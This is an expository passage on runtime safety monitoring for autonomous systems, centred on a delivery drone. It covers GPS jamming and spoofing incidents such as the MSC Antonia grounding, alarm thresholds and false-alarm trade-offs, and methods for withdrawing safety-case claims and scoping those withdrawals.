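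These checks are hard to credit in a safety case because few have a measured success rate. Murphy notes that airliner systems compare satellite positions with other sensors, but engineers designed those comparisons to detect signal failures. Their effectiveness against spoofing is "unquantified", and the systems could give misleading guidance without a warning.

### The grounding of the MSC Antonia

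The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground at the Eliza Shoals, near Jeddah in the Red Sea, on 10 May 2025. Ships broadcast their positions by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) reports that the Antonia's AIS data contained large jumps, including one to a position about 80 kilometres inland.

Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea* reports that the navigators saw their ship appear to jump hundreds of miles south and head off in a new direction. The crew became disoriented, and the ship eventually ran aground. The damage cost millions of dollars, and the salvage took more than five weeks.

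*Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025) reports that Pole Star Global, a ship-tracking company, concluded that fake signals had given the MSC Antonia's crew a false position. The company called this jamming, a word the shipping industry often also uses for spoofing. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* adds that the ship's owner, MSC, had not publicly confirmed the cause. The tracking data are good evidence that the ship's position data were false, but they do not show which instruments the crew relied on or why other ways of fixing the position failed to keep the ship off the shoals.

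Software could easily have recognised a jump of that size. A ship doing 15 knots covers a quarter of a nautical mile in a minute, and moving 200 miles in that time would require a speed of 12,000 knots. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes a milder example from January 2026, when a container ship's reported speed briefly exceeded 100 knots. The US Coast Guard identified a GPS test as the likely cause.

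A crew that knows its displayed position is false still has to find the true one, and near a shoal there may be little time. Mariners in the interviews behind the Down To Earth article also found it difficult to tell interference from a broken instrument, and many of their ships had no clear procedure for it. The decision to stop trusting the position doesn't depend on which of the two is the cause.

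### How common interference is

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli strikes on Iran, interference disrupted more than 1,100 commercial ships in Gulf waters. Hunt takes this figure from Windward, a maritime intelligence company. PortNews (2026) reports that Windward counted an average of 5,131 jamming incidents a day worldwide in the third quarter of 2026. This was up only 0.9% on the previous quarter, but the number of vessels affected rose by 11.7% to 124,235.

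The airline association IATA used recorded flight data from more than 300 operators for its *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026). It counted 28.1 losses of GPS per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. Spoofing appears to be growing faster than jamming. IATA figures quoted in Business Day's *Africa has highest aviation accident rate for commercial flights, SA has none* (2026) show that reports of jamming rose by 67% between 2023 and 2025, and reports of spoofing by 193%.

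Murphy gives a much higher rate for 886 Boeing 777s and 787s. Between June 2024 and May 2025, about 30% of their flights (90,532 of 305,510) had symptoms of interference. Of the affected flights, 72% lost GPS, 19% had position errors and 9% had errors in the date or time. These are long-haul aircraft, and Boeing counted more kinds of symptom than IATA did, so the two rates measure different things.

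Local trends differ too. Latvia's state air navigation company recorded 795 cases of GPS interference in the first nine months of 2026, a quarter fewer than a year earlier, according to bb.lv's *Помех GPS над Латвией стало на четверть меньше* (2026). But Dagens PS's *Rekordmånga GPS-störningar i Östersjön* (2026) reports that a monitoring station on the Danish Baltic island of Bornholm had already recorded 30 cases in 2026, against 16 in all of 2025.

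Interference can also appear where operators do not expect it. On 9 November 2026 it affected about 80 aircraft over the Netherlands and neighbouring areas for about 20 minutes. UA.News' *GPS interference over Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* (2026) reports that seven flights approaching Amsterdam had navigation problems but landed safely with help from air traffic controllers. The delivery drone has no controller to help it, so those safe landings offer its maker little reassurance.

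### Radar and data links

Jamming raises the noise in a radar receiver, so the radar loses weak or distant objects first. The display may also show a bright wedge in the direction of the jammer. Deceptive signals can make the radar display objects that do not exist. A jammed data link has more errors, repeated messages and longer delays before it fails.

GPS interference can also cause communication faults. Aircraft exchange text messages with controllers over a link that uses GPS time, and Murphy lists missing or invalid messages among the effects of interference. Many aircraft functions use the system time and date without checking them against another source. If GPS interference caused both a navigation fault and a message fault, a monitor that treated them as independent evidence would count one cause twice.

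### How an opponent differs from weather

A monitor that misses 5% of foggy pictures in representative tests will miss about 5% of similar pictures in service. But an opponent can look for the cases the monitor misses and use only those.

Suppose a spoofing detector misses 5% of fast drifts and 90% of slow ones. If one drift in 100 were slow by chance, the detector would miss about 6% of all drifts (0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 90%). If an opponent always chose a slow drift, it would miss 90%.

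Baweja argues that if a monitor compares satellite time only with a clock that the satellites keep correcting, a slow enough attack never triggers it, and the error can grow without bound. Baweja derives a bound that applies only after an independent check has raised the alarm and the receiver has stopped correcting its clock. The bound is 114 nanoseconds after one second and 458 nanoseconds after a minute, but nobody has yet validated it against errors measured in the field.

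Opponents can also remove the signals that a receiver would use for comparison. GPS World's *New GNSS interference report released* describes a survey ship in the Baltic that recorded false GPS signals in 2025 while the Russian, European and Chinese systems were jammed, so a receiver there could not check GPS against the other three. The pattern was still a sign of interference, because three systems rarely fail together while a fourth stays strong.

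Deceiving the drone completely is hard because an opponent would have to match the power, timing and direction of the real signals while staying consistent with the inertial sensors and the camera. Kriezis and colleagues note that most spoofing seen so far covers wide areas and has no particular target, which makes it easier to detect. A maker can therefore expect good monitors to catch much of today's interference, but cannot treat that success rate as a limit on what a determined opponent could achieve.

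The drone's safety case only assumed that its signals come from real satellites, and normal receiver readings are weak evidence that they do. Reports from outside the drone can provide more evidence. IATA tells airlines to check official notices of known interference when they plan a flight. A dispatcher who hears that nearby aircraft have false positions has reason to doubt the drone's position too, even if its receiver shows ten satellites at 44 dB-Hz.

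## Deciding that the system has left its envelope

One low reading from the drone's satellite receiver may mean that jamming has begun, or only that the drone tilted for a moment. The monitor needs a rule for turning a stream of readings into a decision. For the satellite signal, the maker might choose these settings:

- The threshold is 35 dB-Hz, the edge of the tested envelope.
- A warning margin of 3 dB lies inside it, so the monitor warns below 38 dB-Hz.
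- The monitor declares an exit after three readings in a row below 35.
- It declares a return only after ten readings in a row at 38 or more.

With one reading a second, the start of a jammed flight might look like this:

| Second | Signal (dB-Hz) | Readings in a row below 35 | Monitor's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 0 | Inside |
| 1 | 37 | 0 | Inside, warning |
| 2 | 34 | 1 | Inside, warning |
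| 3 | 36 | 0 | Inside, warning |
| 4 | 34 | 1 | Inside, warning |
| 5 | 33 | 2 | Inside, warning |
| 6 | 32 | 3 | Exit |
| 7 | 36 | 0 | Still outside |

The dip at second 2 does not trigger an exit because the next reading is back above 35. The recovery at second 7 does not end the exit. If the monitor used 35 in both directions and acted on every reading, a signal hovering around that value would make the drone repeatedly start and abandon its approach.

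### What the delay costs

Suppose the signal drops below 35 just after a reading. The next three readings come one, two and three seconds later, and at 10 m/s the drone flies 30 metres before the monitor declares an exit. If the drone then brakes at 5 m/s², it needs another 10 metres to stop.

During those three seconds, the drone relies on a claim that the tests no longer support. The maker can avoid this by counting readings below 38 instead of 35. If the signal never falls faster than 1 dB per second, it loses at most 3 dB during the delay, so the monitor declares the exit by the time the signal reaches 35. The drone will then abandon some flights on which the signal would have stayed above 35. No practical margin helps when someone switches on a strong jammer nearby and the signal drops from 44 to 30 between two readings.

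Taking ten readings a second would cut the delay to 0.3 seconds, or 3 metres. But readings so close together often share a cause, such as one reflection from a wall, so requiring three low readings in a row gives less protection against false alarms. Suppose 5% of readings are low by accident. If these low readings are independent, the chance that any three given consecutive readings are all low is 1 in 8,000. If each low reading has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the chance is 1 in 80.

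An opponent can also exploit the rule. A jammer that transmits for two seconds and pauses for one never produces three low readings in a row. A rule of three low readings in the last five would catch it but would cause more false alarms.

### False alarms and missed exits

Suppose one minute of flight in 1,000 is outside the envelope. The monitor catches 99% of those minutes and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 100,000 minutes of flight, the results are:

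| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the envelope | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Inside the envelope | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms (about 9%) are real, because the system spends far more minutes inside the envelope than outside it. The absence of an alarm is much stronger evidence, since only one in about 99,000 minutes without an alarm is outside the envelope.

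In a region with heavy jamming, a much larger share of the same monitor's alarms would be real. If the system were outside the envelope for one minute in ten, the share would be about 92%. To judge how far to believe an alarm, an operator therefore needs to know how common exits are as well as how accurate the monitor is.

A dispatcher who finds that ten alarms in eleven are false will probably start to ignore them. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, warn that people typically ignore very cautious monitors, which defeats the monitors' purpose. They would accept some missed dangers and some false alarms, but count a missed danger as worse.

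If the drone responds automatically, nobody has to believe the alarm, but false alarms reduce availability. If each minute has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of 20-minute delivery flights would have at least one and fail unnecessarily. A less sensitive setting might flag 0.1% of minutes inside the envelope and catch 90% of those outside. False alarms would then affect only 2% of flights, and 47% of alarms would be real, but the monitor would miss ten of every 100 minutes outside the envelope instead of one.

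Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) studied drift detectors, programs that test whether recent data still resemble a reference sample. In daily runs over 30 days, one detector raised false alarms nearly every day when batches had fewer than 200 samples. A standard correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows, greatly reduced false alarms in three other detectors but made them less sensitive to real changes.

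The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on the consequences of each kind of error. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) calculates this rate for simulated robot arms that follow written instructions. Stopping a failing attempt early saves time, while a false alarm means resetting the robot and starting again. Even a detector that spotted every failure immediately would be worth using only if it interrupted no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of the attempts that would have succeeded. The robot did worse with one real monitor, tuned to a target false-alarm rate of 5%, than with no monitor.

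Those limits are so low because a failed attempt in the simulation wastes only time, whereas an exit that the delivery drone's monitor misses could injure someone. The monitor raises 999 false alarms for every 99 real ones, so each real alarm must prevent about ten times as much harm as a false one causes. If one exit in 100 would otherwise end in an unsafe landing, and the alarm always prevents it, the monitor is worth using when an unsafe landing is at least 1,000 times as bad as an undelivered parcel. It is easy to accept that landing on a child is that bad, but not that landing on a flower bed is.

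An accurate alarm can also come too late. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restarted failed attempts from saved points to see which ones the robot could still rescue. In one set of 66 failures, only 14 contained a point from which the robot had about an even chance or better of succeeding by carrying on. When the robot could also use a scripted recovery movement, the number rose to 34. How early an alarm must come therefore depends on the available response. A warning to a human driver has to come earlier than one to an automatic brake, as Tesla's late alerts illustrate.

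### Missing and contradictory telemetry

If the satellite receiver stops reporting, the monitor has no low readings to count. Two arguments support treating this silence as an exit from the envelope. First, the dispatcher may rely on the safety claim only with evidence that the flight is inside the envelope, and there is now no such evidence. Second, the conditions that cause an exit can also cause the silence. For example, strong jamming can stop a receiver from reporting any satellites.

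An incident that Rushby describes shows the danger of treating the absence of a warning as evidence that a system is working. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the healthier one was in charge. It calculated the right commands, but a fault kept it from sending them. The backup system never took over, because the computers indicated that they had not both failed.

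Rushby's remedy is to add a deadline. A monitor can never detect a breach of the rule "the pumps will run eventually", because the pumps might still run later, but it can detect a breach of "the pumps run at least once an hour". The drone's rule could likewise require a valid satellite reading at least every two seconds.

The argument against treating odd data as an exit is that the data may be true and the response may do harm. In May 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 was rolling at more than 40 degrees a second during a violent upset. The display system treated that figure as implausible and reset itself, which blanked the pilots' displays while they were recovering the aircraft. Security is another concern, because if every gap in the data counts as an exit, an opponent can stop a whole fleet by jamming its data links.

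The A300 incident is a stronger argument against responding hastily than against withdrawing a claim. The dispatcher can stop relying on the safety claim while the drone keeps flying and the screen keeps showing the reading, marked as doubtful. A short gap in the readings need not count as an exit if the last reading was far enough inside the limit. If the wind was 4 m/s and cannot rise by more than 2 m/s each second, it needs at least three seconds to reach the limit of 10 m/s. After that, the missing reading should count as an exit.

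Contradictory readings need a similar test. If one sensor puts the drone at 30 metres and another at 36, both readings are within the German person detector's range of 20 to 50 metres, and the monitor can record the difference as a possible fault. If the readings are 45 and 55, the cautious choice is to count the drone as outside the range until another source shows which is right. A disagreement larger than any in the tests should count as an exit even if both readings are within range, since both may be wrong.

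### A monitor that shares the failed sensor

A monitor may fail for the same reason as the component it checks. Bloomfield and Rushby consider self-driving cars with a safety system that checks every planned movement against a computer model of the surroundings. If the perception software has missed a pedestrian, the pedestrian is absent from the model, and the safety system approves a movement that would hit them.

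Even a small overlap between the causes of software failures and monitor failures can make undetected failures much more common. Suppose the drone's landing software fails on one landing in 1,000 and the monitor misses one failure in 100. If the two are independent, an undetected failure occurs once in 100,000 landings. If a tenth of the software failures come from something that also blinds the monitor, such as dirt on a shared lens, the rate rises to about 11 in 100,000.

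Separate sensors reduce the overlap in failures. Bloomfield and Rushby think that running different designs side by side usually improves reliability, but they see no feasible way to prove that the designs fail independently, because some situations are hard for all of them. Multiplying two designs' failure rates to estimate how often both fail is therefore too optimistic.

Torfah and colleagues suggest that a monitor for a camera-based system should perhaps avoid the camera's pictures and use information such as the weather and the time of day. Yet in the German flight trial, only a measure of the picture revealed the tape on the lens. The two positions are compatible if a blurred picture counts as a good reason to declare an exit, but a normal-looking picture is not enough to show that the drone is inside the envelope.

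### The monitor's own envelope

The 99% figure for the drone's monitor also comes from tests under certain conditions. If 20% of real exits are of a kind the tests never included, such as a new form of spoofing, the evidence supports a catch rate of only 0.8 × 99%, or about 79%.

A monitor that keeps learning in service may not avoid this problem. *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, a 2026 paper, tested one on simulated robots and reported that it wrongly flagged 8% to 9% of successful attempts under most conditions, but 19% to 37% when changes compounded and failures became common. In one set of tasks, a version that adjusted its threshold after every attempt flagged only 29% of failing attempts, because it had learned from failures too, while a version that adjusted only after successes flagged 94%. For a safety case, each adjustment also makes it uncertain whether earlier tests of the monitor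 still apply.

The monitor seems to need a second monitor to check that it is inside its own envelope, the second would need a third, and so on without end. Christensen and colleagues leave neural-network detectors out of their method partly for this reason, since such a detector "would itself require another ODD".

Bloomfield and Rushby would stop the regress with layers of protection that become simpler towards the end. Nuclear power stations usually have three. The control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within safe bounds, and a shutdown system stops it if the others fail. A self-driving car could have a learned safety system around its main software, with a conventional emergency brake that has no learned parts as the last layer. The learned safety system does not need to be perfect, only good enough to make the brake's interventions tolerably rare.

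On the drone, the last layer might be a laser rangefinder that stops the descent when it detects anything taller than half a metre on the ground. The rangefinder has an envelope too, since thick fog scatters its light. But it measures one quantity by a known physical process, so engineers can test it across nearly its whole range and predict when it will fail. The regress then ends at a few assumptions that people can check directly.

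A simple check is not necessarily independent. Bloomfield and Rushby give a geofence enforced by a conventional navigation system as an example of a check that needs no learned components. If the geofence relies on satellite positioning, spoofing would corrupt its position data as well as the rest of the drone's.

Simple checks also detect fewer dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which automatic emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. Simple guards can also intervene abruptly. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several guards, each for a narrow set of conditions such as motorway driving or dense traffic, with a detector that selects the right one. The detector would need strong assurance too, but they think its task may be simple enough for conventional software.

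### Four ways to avoid an exit

A maker can reduce its dependence on monitors by preventing exits. Gyllenhammar, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation*, hold that a complete safety case for an automated vehicle has to ensure that the vehicle will not leave its ODD. They offer four strategies, which Warg (2020), in *ESPLANADE*, the final report of a Swedish research project, summarises. Applied to the drone, they might look like this:

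| Strategy | Example on the drone | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Build the limit into the system | Software caps the drone's speed | The cap has a fault |
| Check before accepting the mission | Take-off only with an hour of daylight left | The flight takes longer than planned |
| Fix the condition in advance | Deliveries only to surveyed gardens | A customer puts up a washing line |
| Measure during operation | Picture sharpness and satellite signal | The alarm is late or missing |

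Warg's example of a built-in limit is a driving feature's top speed of 60 km/h, which needs no check on the road. Such limits suit conditions the system controls. Sunset is predictable, so a check before take-off works well for daylight. Fog and jamming can begin at any point in the flight, so the system must rely mainly on measuring them as it flies, and those measurements can be late or wrong.

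The Swedish project also describes a lorry that monitors its surroundings to confirm that it is inside its ODD and will stay there. When it detects that the ODD is about to end, it prompts the driver to take over, and if the driver does not respond, it brakes to a standstill in its lane. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues, 2021) likewise treats such stable states as a way to stay in the ODD throughout the operation.

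A system can stop before leaving its ODD if it can detect the boundary in advance, as a lorry can with a motorway exit. But fog can thicken around a lorry that has already stopped, and a drone cannot hover until the weather clears. For conditions like these, the claim that the system will never leave its ODD is too strong, and the safety case also needs the separate argument about operation outside the ODD that Hawkins and colleagues require.

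### Predicting an exit

The lorry needs a warning before it leaves its ODD. For slow changes, a simple projection may be enough. If the satellite signal is at 44 dB-Hz and falling steadily by 1 dB every ten seconds, it will reach 35 dB-Hz in 90 seconds. When several conditions interact, engineers can train a monitor on examples of runs that went wrong. Torfah and colleagues say designers usually base how far ahead they predict on how long the fallback takes. If the drone takes six seconds to stop and climb away, a warning five seconds ahead is too late.

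Torfah and colleagues tried this on TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that uses a wing camera to estimate an aircraft's distance from the runway centreline. They ran 500 simulations and labelled each moment by whether, starting five time steps later, the aircraft stayed within its limit of 2.5 metres from the centreline for at least eight of the next ten steps. They then trained a decision tree on these examples, which is a chain of yes-or-no questions that an engineer can read.

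They first gave the monitor the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position. It raised alarms mainly on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow caused errors in the camera software. But in many simulations the aircraft left the runway near the 1,000-foot markers, where long skid marks covered the centreline. The monitor had no information about skid marks, so it could not warn of them.

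Torfah and colleagues then added that information. The new monitor raised an alarm after ten steps on skid marks, and a stand-in for a human pilot steered the aircraft back to the centre. TaxiNet took over again as soon as the marks ended. The example runs show that the method can work in a simulator, but the designers found the missing condition only because they saw the aircraft leave the runway.

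In the bachelor's thesis *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, Cluitmans (2025) applied a variation of the method to a simulated car that had to avoid a parked one. The monitor made predictions one second ahead and braked the car when it predicted a collision. Cluitmans retrained it 50 times, adding 2,000 new runs each time. No collisions occurred in the simplest scene, where the monitor had information on whether the cars were in the same lane.

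In a harder scene without that information, collisions fell to nearly zero after about 20 rounds of training, and every collision followed a late alarm. In the hardest scene, where the car had to pull out from behind the parked one, collisions were still fairly rare, but in some rounds the monitor raised an alarm on nearly every run. The car would then brake on nearly every attempt to leave the parking space, which would make it of little use. Cluitmans thinks the monitor had fitted the training examples too closely.

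Predictive monitors seem to give earlier warning of some failures. On one set of long robot tasks, in 48% of failing attempts, the monitor in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* raised an alarm before the time the fastest successful attempt took to finish, compared with 39% for a monitor that did not keep learning. But prediction needs some advance sign. Fading light and thickening fog provide one, while a jammer doesn't affect the drone's readings until it is switched on.

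## How the claim is withdrawn, and for how much of the operation

An alarm on the delivery drone reports a measurement, such as an image sharpness score of 0.04, but the safety case consists of claims about navigation, software and flight controls. To withdraw the right claims, someone has to know which ones relied on sharp images. A dispatcher with a drone in the air has no time to search a long document, so the maker has to work out beforehand which claims depend on each measurement.

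### Preparing the challenges

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, set out a method for this, which they developed at the University of York. They take a finished safety case and ask, for each element, what could happen in service to undermine it. Each answer becomes a "challenge claim", which is hypothetical until evidence for it appears. Applied to the drone's landing software, the method has six steps:

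1. **Choose an element of the safety case.** Here it is the claim that the landing trials are sufficient to show that the software finds the landing spot.
2. **Write the challenge.** The pictures in service differ from those in the trials.
3. **Name the evidence that would support the challenge.** This would be measurements of the pictures in service.
4. **Choose a monitor, meaning what to observe.** The drone observes the output of its landing camera.
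5. **Choose a criterion, meaning the property to judge.** The property is the sharpness score.
6. **Set a trigger, the value that counts as evidence against the claim.** The maker chooses three pictures in a row with a score below 0.1.

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy use the same challenge for a self-driving car, whose operating context may differ from the one its developers predicted. Their monitor checks properties of camera images, such as light levels, surfaces and colours, and the trigger is images outside the range of the test images.

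The maker then repeats the steps for the rest of the safety case:

| Element | Challenge | Monitor and criterion | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption that satellite signals are genuine | Someone is sending false signals | Difference between the satellite position and the motion sensors' estimate | A 100-metre jump within a second |
| Claim that the software detects people | It misses more people than it did in testing | Misses per 1,000 landings, from reviewed recordings | 10% above the rate in the tests |
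| Results of the landing trials | The drone now runs different software | Software version number | Any version the trials did not cover |

Some of these monitors are office procedures. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy include bug reports, notices of changes to the vehicle, and a maintenance record showing that a camera has gone six months without calibration.

A trigger can also come before the claim fails. The 10% figure is from the car example, where the tests had comfortably exceeded the safety requirement. The car would still meet the requirement when the trigger was reached, so engineers would have time to investigate.

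The method requires a maker to consider every element, but it finds only the challenges that somebody thinks of. The designers who left skid marks out of their runway monitor might also have left them out of a list of challenges. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy illustrate the method with a simplified example and do not evaluate how well the resulting monitors perform in service, which they leave to later work.

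### From one challenge to the top-level claim

When the sharpness score stays at 0.04, the challenge passes up the drone's safety case:

- The pictures on this flight differ from those in the trials, so the challenge is true.
- The claim that the trials are sufficient loses its support for this flight.
- The claim that the software finds the spot and detects people depends on those trials, so it loses its support as well.
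- The top-level claim needs navigation, software and flight controls together, so it goes too.

Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, give general rules for tracing such effects. A challenge to evidence calls into question every claim that relies on it. A challenge to context spreads further, because context applies to a claim and everything beneath it. In their example, a safety case claims an aircraft is safe within its operating limits, and the aircraft then exceeds them. The drone's four limits are context for its top-level claim, so breaking any one of them initially calls the whole tree into question.

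Kelly and McDermid call this the potential effect, and it is deliberately pessimistic. An engineer then examines each item to find the actual effect. Kelly and McDermid recommend recording the reason for each decision that an item is unaffected, because a mistake there can hide the full consequences of a change. For exits the maker can foresee, an engineer can do this work before the drone enters service.

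### The claims that survive

Suppose the drone's safety case also has a separate claim that the battery will not catch fire. Jamming then pushes the satellite signal down to 30 dB-Hz on a clear, calm day:

| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation brings the drone to the right garden | Position errors at 35 dB-Hz or more | Withdrawn |
| The software finds the spot and detects people | Landings with a sharpness score of at least 0.1 | Stands |
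| The flight controls hold the drone steady | Touchdowns in winds up to 10 m/s, with good satellite signals | Stands only if the controls do not need the satellite position |
| The battery does not catch fire | Bench tests of heat and charging | Stands |
| Fewer than one unsafe landing in 1,000 | The three landing claims together | Withdrawn |

Radio noise does not heat a battery, so jamming does not directly affect the battery claim. It can still undermine the claim indirectly if the bench tests covered only normal deliveries, because a drone that cannot find the garden may circle for another 15 minutes and drain its battery further than a normal delivery would. Kelly and McDermid warn that the tree shows only some of the dependencies in a safety case, and that engineers need other models to trace the rest.

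Dividing a safety case into modules makes this easier. Mirzaei, Cârlan and colleagues explain in *Design-time Specification of Dynamic Modular Safety Cases* (2022) that well-chosen modules confine the effects of a change to part of the case. If battery safety has its own module, with its flight-time assumptions written at the boundary, an engineer can check them without rereading the fire tests.

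### Setting the scope

A withdrawal has to specify the function, the vehicles, the place and the period. "The drone is no longer safe" leaves all four open. The scope depends on what the evidence shows about the cause:

| | One drone loses its signal | A whole region is jammed |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Drone 7 reads 30 dB-Hz, and four others nearby read 44 | All five drones in the area read about 30 |
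| Function | Satellite navigation | Satellite navigation |
| Vehicles | Drone 7 | Every drone, including those waiting to take off |
| Place | Wherever drone 7 flies | The jammed area, plus a margin |
| Period | From the first low reading until an engineer finds the cause | From the first low reading until there is evidence that the jamming has ended |

In the first case, the most likely cause is a fault in drone 7 or a weak jammer close to it. If the cause is a damaged antenna, the problem will continue in the next town. In the second case, moving to the next town may solve the problem.

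Comparing readings across drones is a good way to tell the two apart. If each drone has an independent 1% chance of an accidental low reading at any moment, the chance that at least four out of five have one together is about one in 20 million, so a common cause is far more likely. GPS World reports that SecureUTM 2, a European drone traffic project, used simulated flights with real hardware to validate both detecting jamming on board and inferring interference from a whole fleet. Spoofing is harder to map this way because every drone may still read 44 dB-Hz.

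At first, the evidence may not show how much of the operation the withdrawal should cover. Withdrawing the claim for the whole area protects the other drones if the jamming is widespread, but it lets someone with a small jammer stop every delivery in town by targeting one drone. A reasonable compromise is to hold new departures to the area for a few minutes while the dispatcher compares readings. Drones already there need an immediate decision, which can be based on their own readings.

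The same question arises when evidence builds up slowly. If a fleet of cars misses too many pedestrians, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy recommend that engineers check whether the problem affects all the cars or only those in one region. Until the engineers fix it, the operator may have to avoid certain environments or lower the speed, and the top-level claim should state those restrictions. In the extreme case, the operator would have to ground the fleet.

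### A record of the challenge

*Defeater Cards* offers a form for recording a challenge and its scope. The writer records what the challenge affects, why it matters, who raised it, when it arises, where it applies and how to respond. Under "where", the writer names both the component and the operating conditions. Without a stated scope, people may ignore a real failure or apply it to operations it doesn't affect.

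One completed card concerns a small drone flying beyond its pilot's sight. The drone has to detect other aircraft by combining radar, a camera and the position broadcasts that aircraft transmit. The safety case claims that it reliably identifies all nearby hazards. In some conditions the sensors disagree, and the drone switches back and forth between avoiding an object and ignoring it. The main entries are:

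| Question | Entry on the card |
|---|---|
| Why does it matter? | The argument treats several sensors as a safeguard, but combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify their errors |
| What does the analysis assume? | Sensor noise has the same statistical pattern in every environment |
| When does it arise? | In glare near the horizon or partial cloud, and on 15% of 100 test missions |
| Where does it apply? | To the software that combines the sensors, on daytime flights in mixed visibility |
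| How should the maker respond? | Stop the camera from pointing too near the sun |
| What risk remains? | The drone may still miss an aircraft, especially if several sensors degrade together |

On two of eight test flights, the drone took longer than its two-second limit to act after a detection. The card therefore supports withdrawing the detection claim for daytime flights in mixed visibility but keeping it for other conditions. The proposed remedy addresses glare but not partial cloud, and some airframes cannot use it, so the card's status is still "open".

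Using a form does not ensure that people fill it in honestly. *Defeater Cards* acknowledges that a project could record many minor challenges and leave out the serious ones, so that its safety case looks more robust than it is.

### Indicators for a whole fleet

Some evidence against a claim appears only over thousands of flights. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires makers to track safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold, linked to a claim in the safety case. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that crossing the threshold means the claim is false, but staying within it doesn't prove the claim true.

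That rule suits a count of unsafe landings. It is too strong for an indicator such as the share of blurred pictures, because a rise in that share normally weakens the evidence for the claim without showing that the claim is false. A maker who uses both should label them differently, since only the landing count justifies telling customers that the drones have become less safe.

Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as unsafe landings. Leading indicators give earlier signs, such as unexpected activations of a safety mechanism. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone, and the drone example shows why. A fleet of 500 drones, each making ten deliveries a day, could have nearly five unsafe landings a day without breaking the claim of fewer than one in 1,000. If fog doubled that rate, there would be about five more unsafe landings each day while analysts waited for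 the increase to become clear.

When an indicator crosses its threshold, Ratiu and colleagues would match the response to the increase in risk. Operators might reduce speed, exclude an area with a geofence or ground the fleet. Ratiu and colleagues also warn that a safety case may be too large for every branch to have an indicator, and that a leading indicator may not leave enough time to act. They therefore propose indicators that check the other indicators. One of these detects accidents that happened without any lower-level indicator first crossing its threshold.

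### Dynamic safety cases

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Habli and Pai, 2015) proposes a safety case in which monitors supply operational data to the argument. When a reading contradicts an assumption, software can update some parts of the argument automatically and assign others to people for revision, provided the argument is in a form the software can process.

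This goes against the traditional view, summarised by Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, that engineers should not update an argument often, because needing to change it after the system enters service suggests that it was invalid to begin with. The objection has some force. If the drone meets fog on a fifth of its flights, the maker misjudged the delivery area and should rewrite the argument, but a single foggy flight does not require a rewrite.

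Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues, in *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, built a dynamic safety case for Troupe, a NASA project to develop rovers that map their surroundings together. The rovers' position sensor is noisy, and large errors can throw off the filter that smooths its readings. The safety case initially estimates that each of two checks will stop 99% of the large errors it targets. Onboard monitors examine the position data, and one requirement is to raise a flag if the quality reading stays critical for more than a second. The ground control software collects the results so people can see whether estimates such as the 99% still hold.

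*Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025), a paper on robots that work alongside people, finds that practical applications of such systems are still scarce.

### Conditional safety certificates

A conditional safety certificate, or ConSert, contains several claims prepared in advance, each with its own conditions. The certificate is written in a form that a computer can evaluate during operation, so the system can choose among the claims. *Digital Dependability Identities* (2021) explains that experts check the safety argument by hand before they issue the certificate, as they would for an ordinary one.

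Reich, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities*, give the example of two lorries driving close together to save fuel. A person drives the first lorry, and the second controls its own distance. Its certificate offers three levels:

| Level | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Small gap | Radio delay under 300 milliseconds, a healthy speed sensor on the second lorry, and a speed reading from the first that is at most 2 km/h too high |
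| Larger gap | The same, except that the reading may be up to 4 km/h too high |
| No automated following | None of the above holds |

The first lorry measures its speed in two ways, from its wheels and from its engine. If the wheel measurement fails, it can guarantee its speed only to within 4 km/h, and the second lorry automatically moves to the larger gap. Reich and colleagues assume that the first lorry brakes at no more than 9.81 m/s². If it reports 80 km/h but is doing 78, it can stop about 1.2 metres sooner than its reported speed implies. If it is doing 76, the difference is about 2.5 metres. The larger gap therefore needs to be only about 1.2 metres longer, and the two lorries can keep most of the fuel saving.

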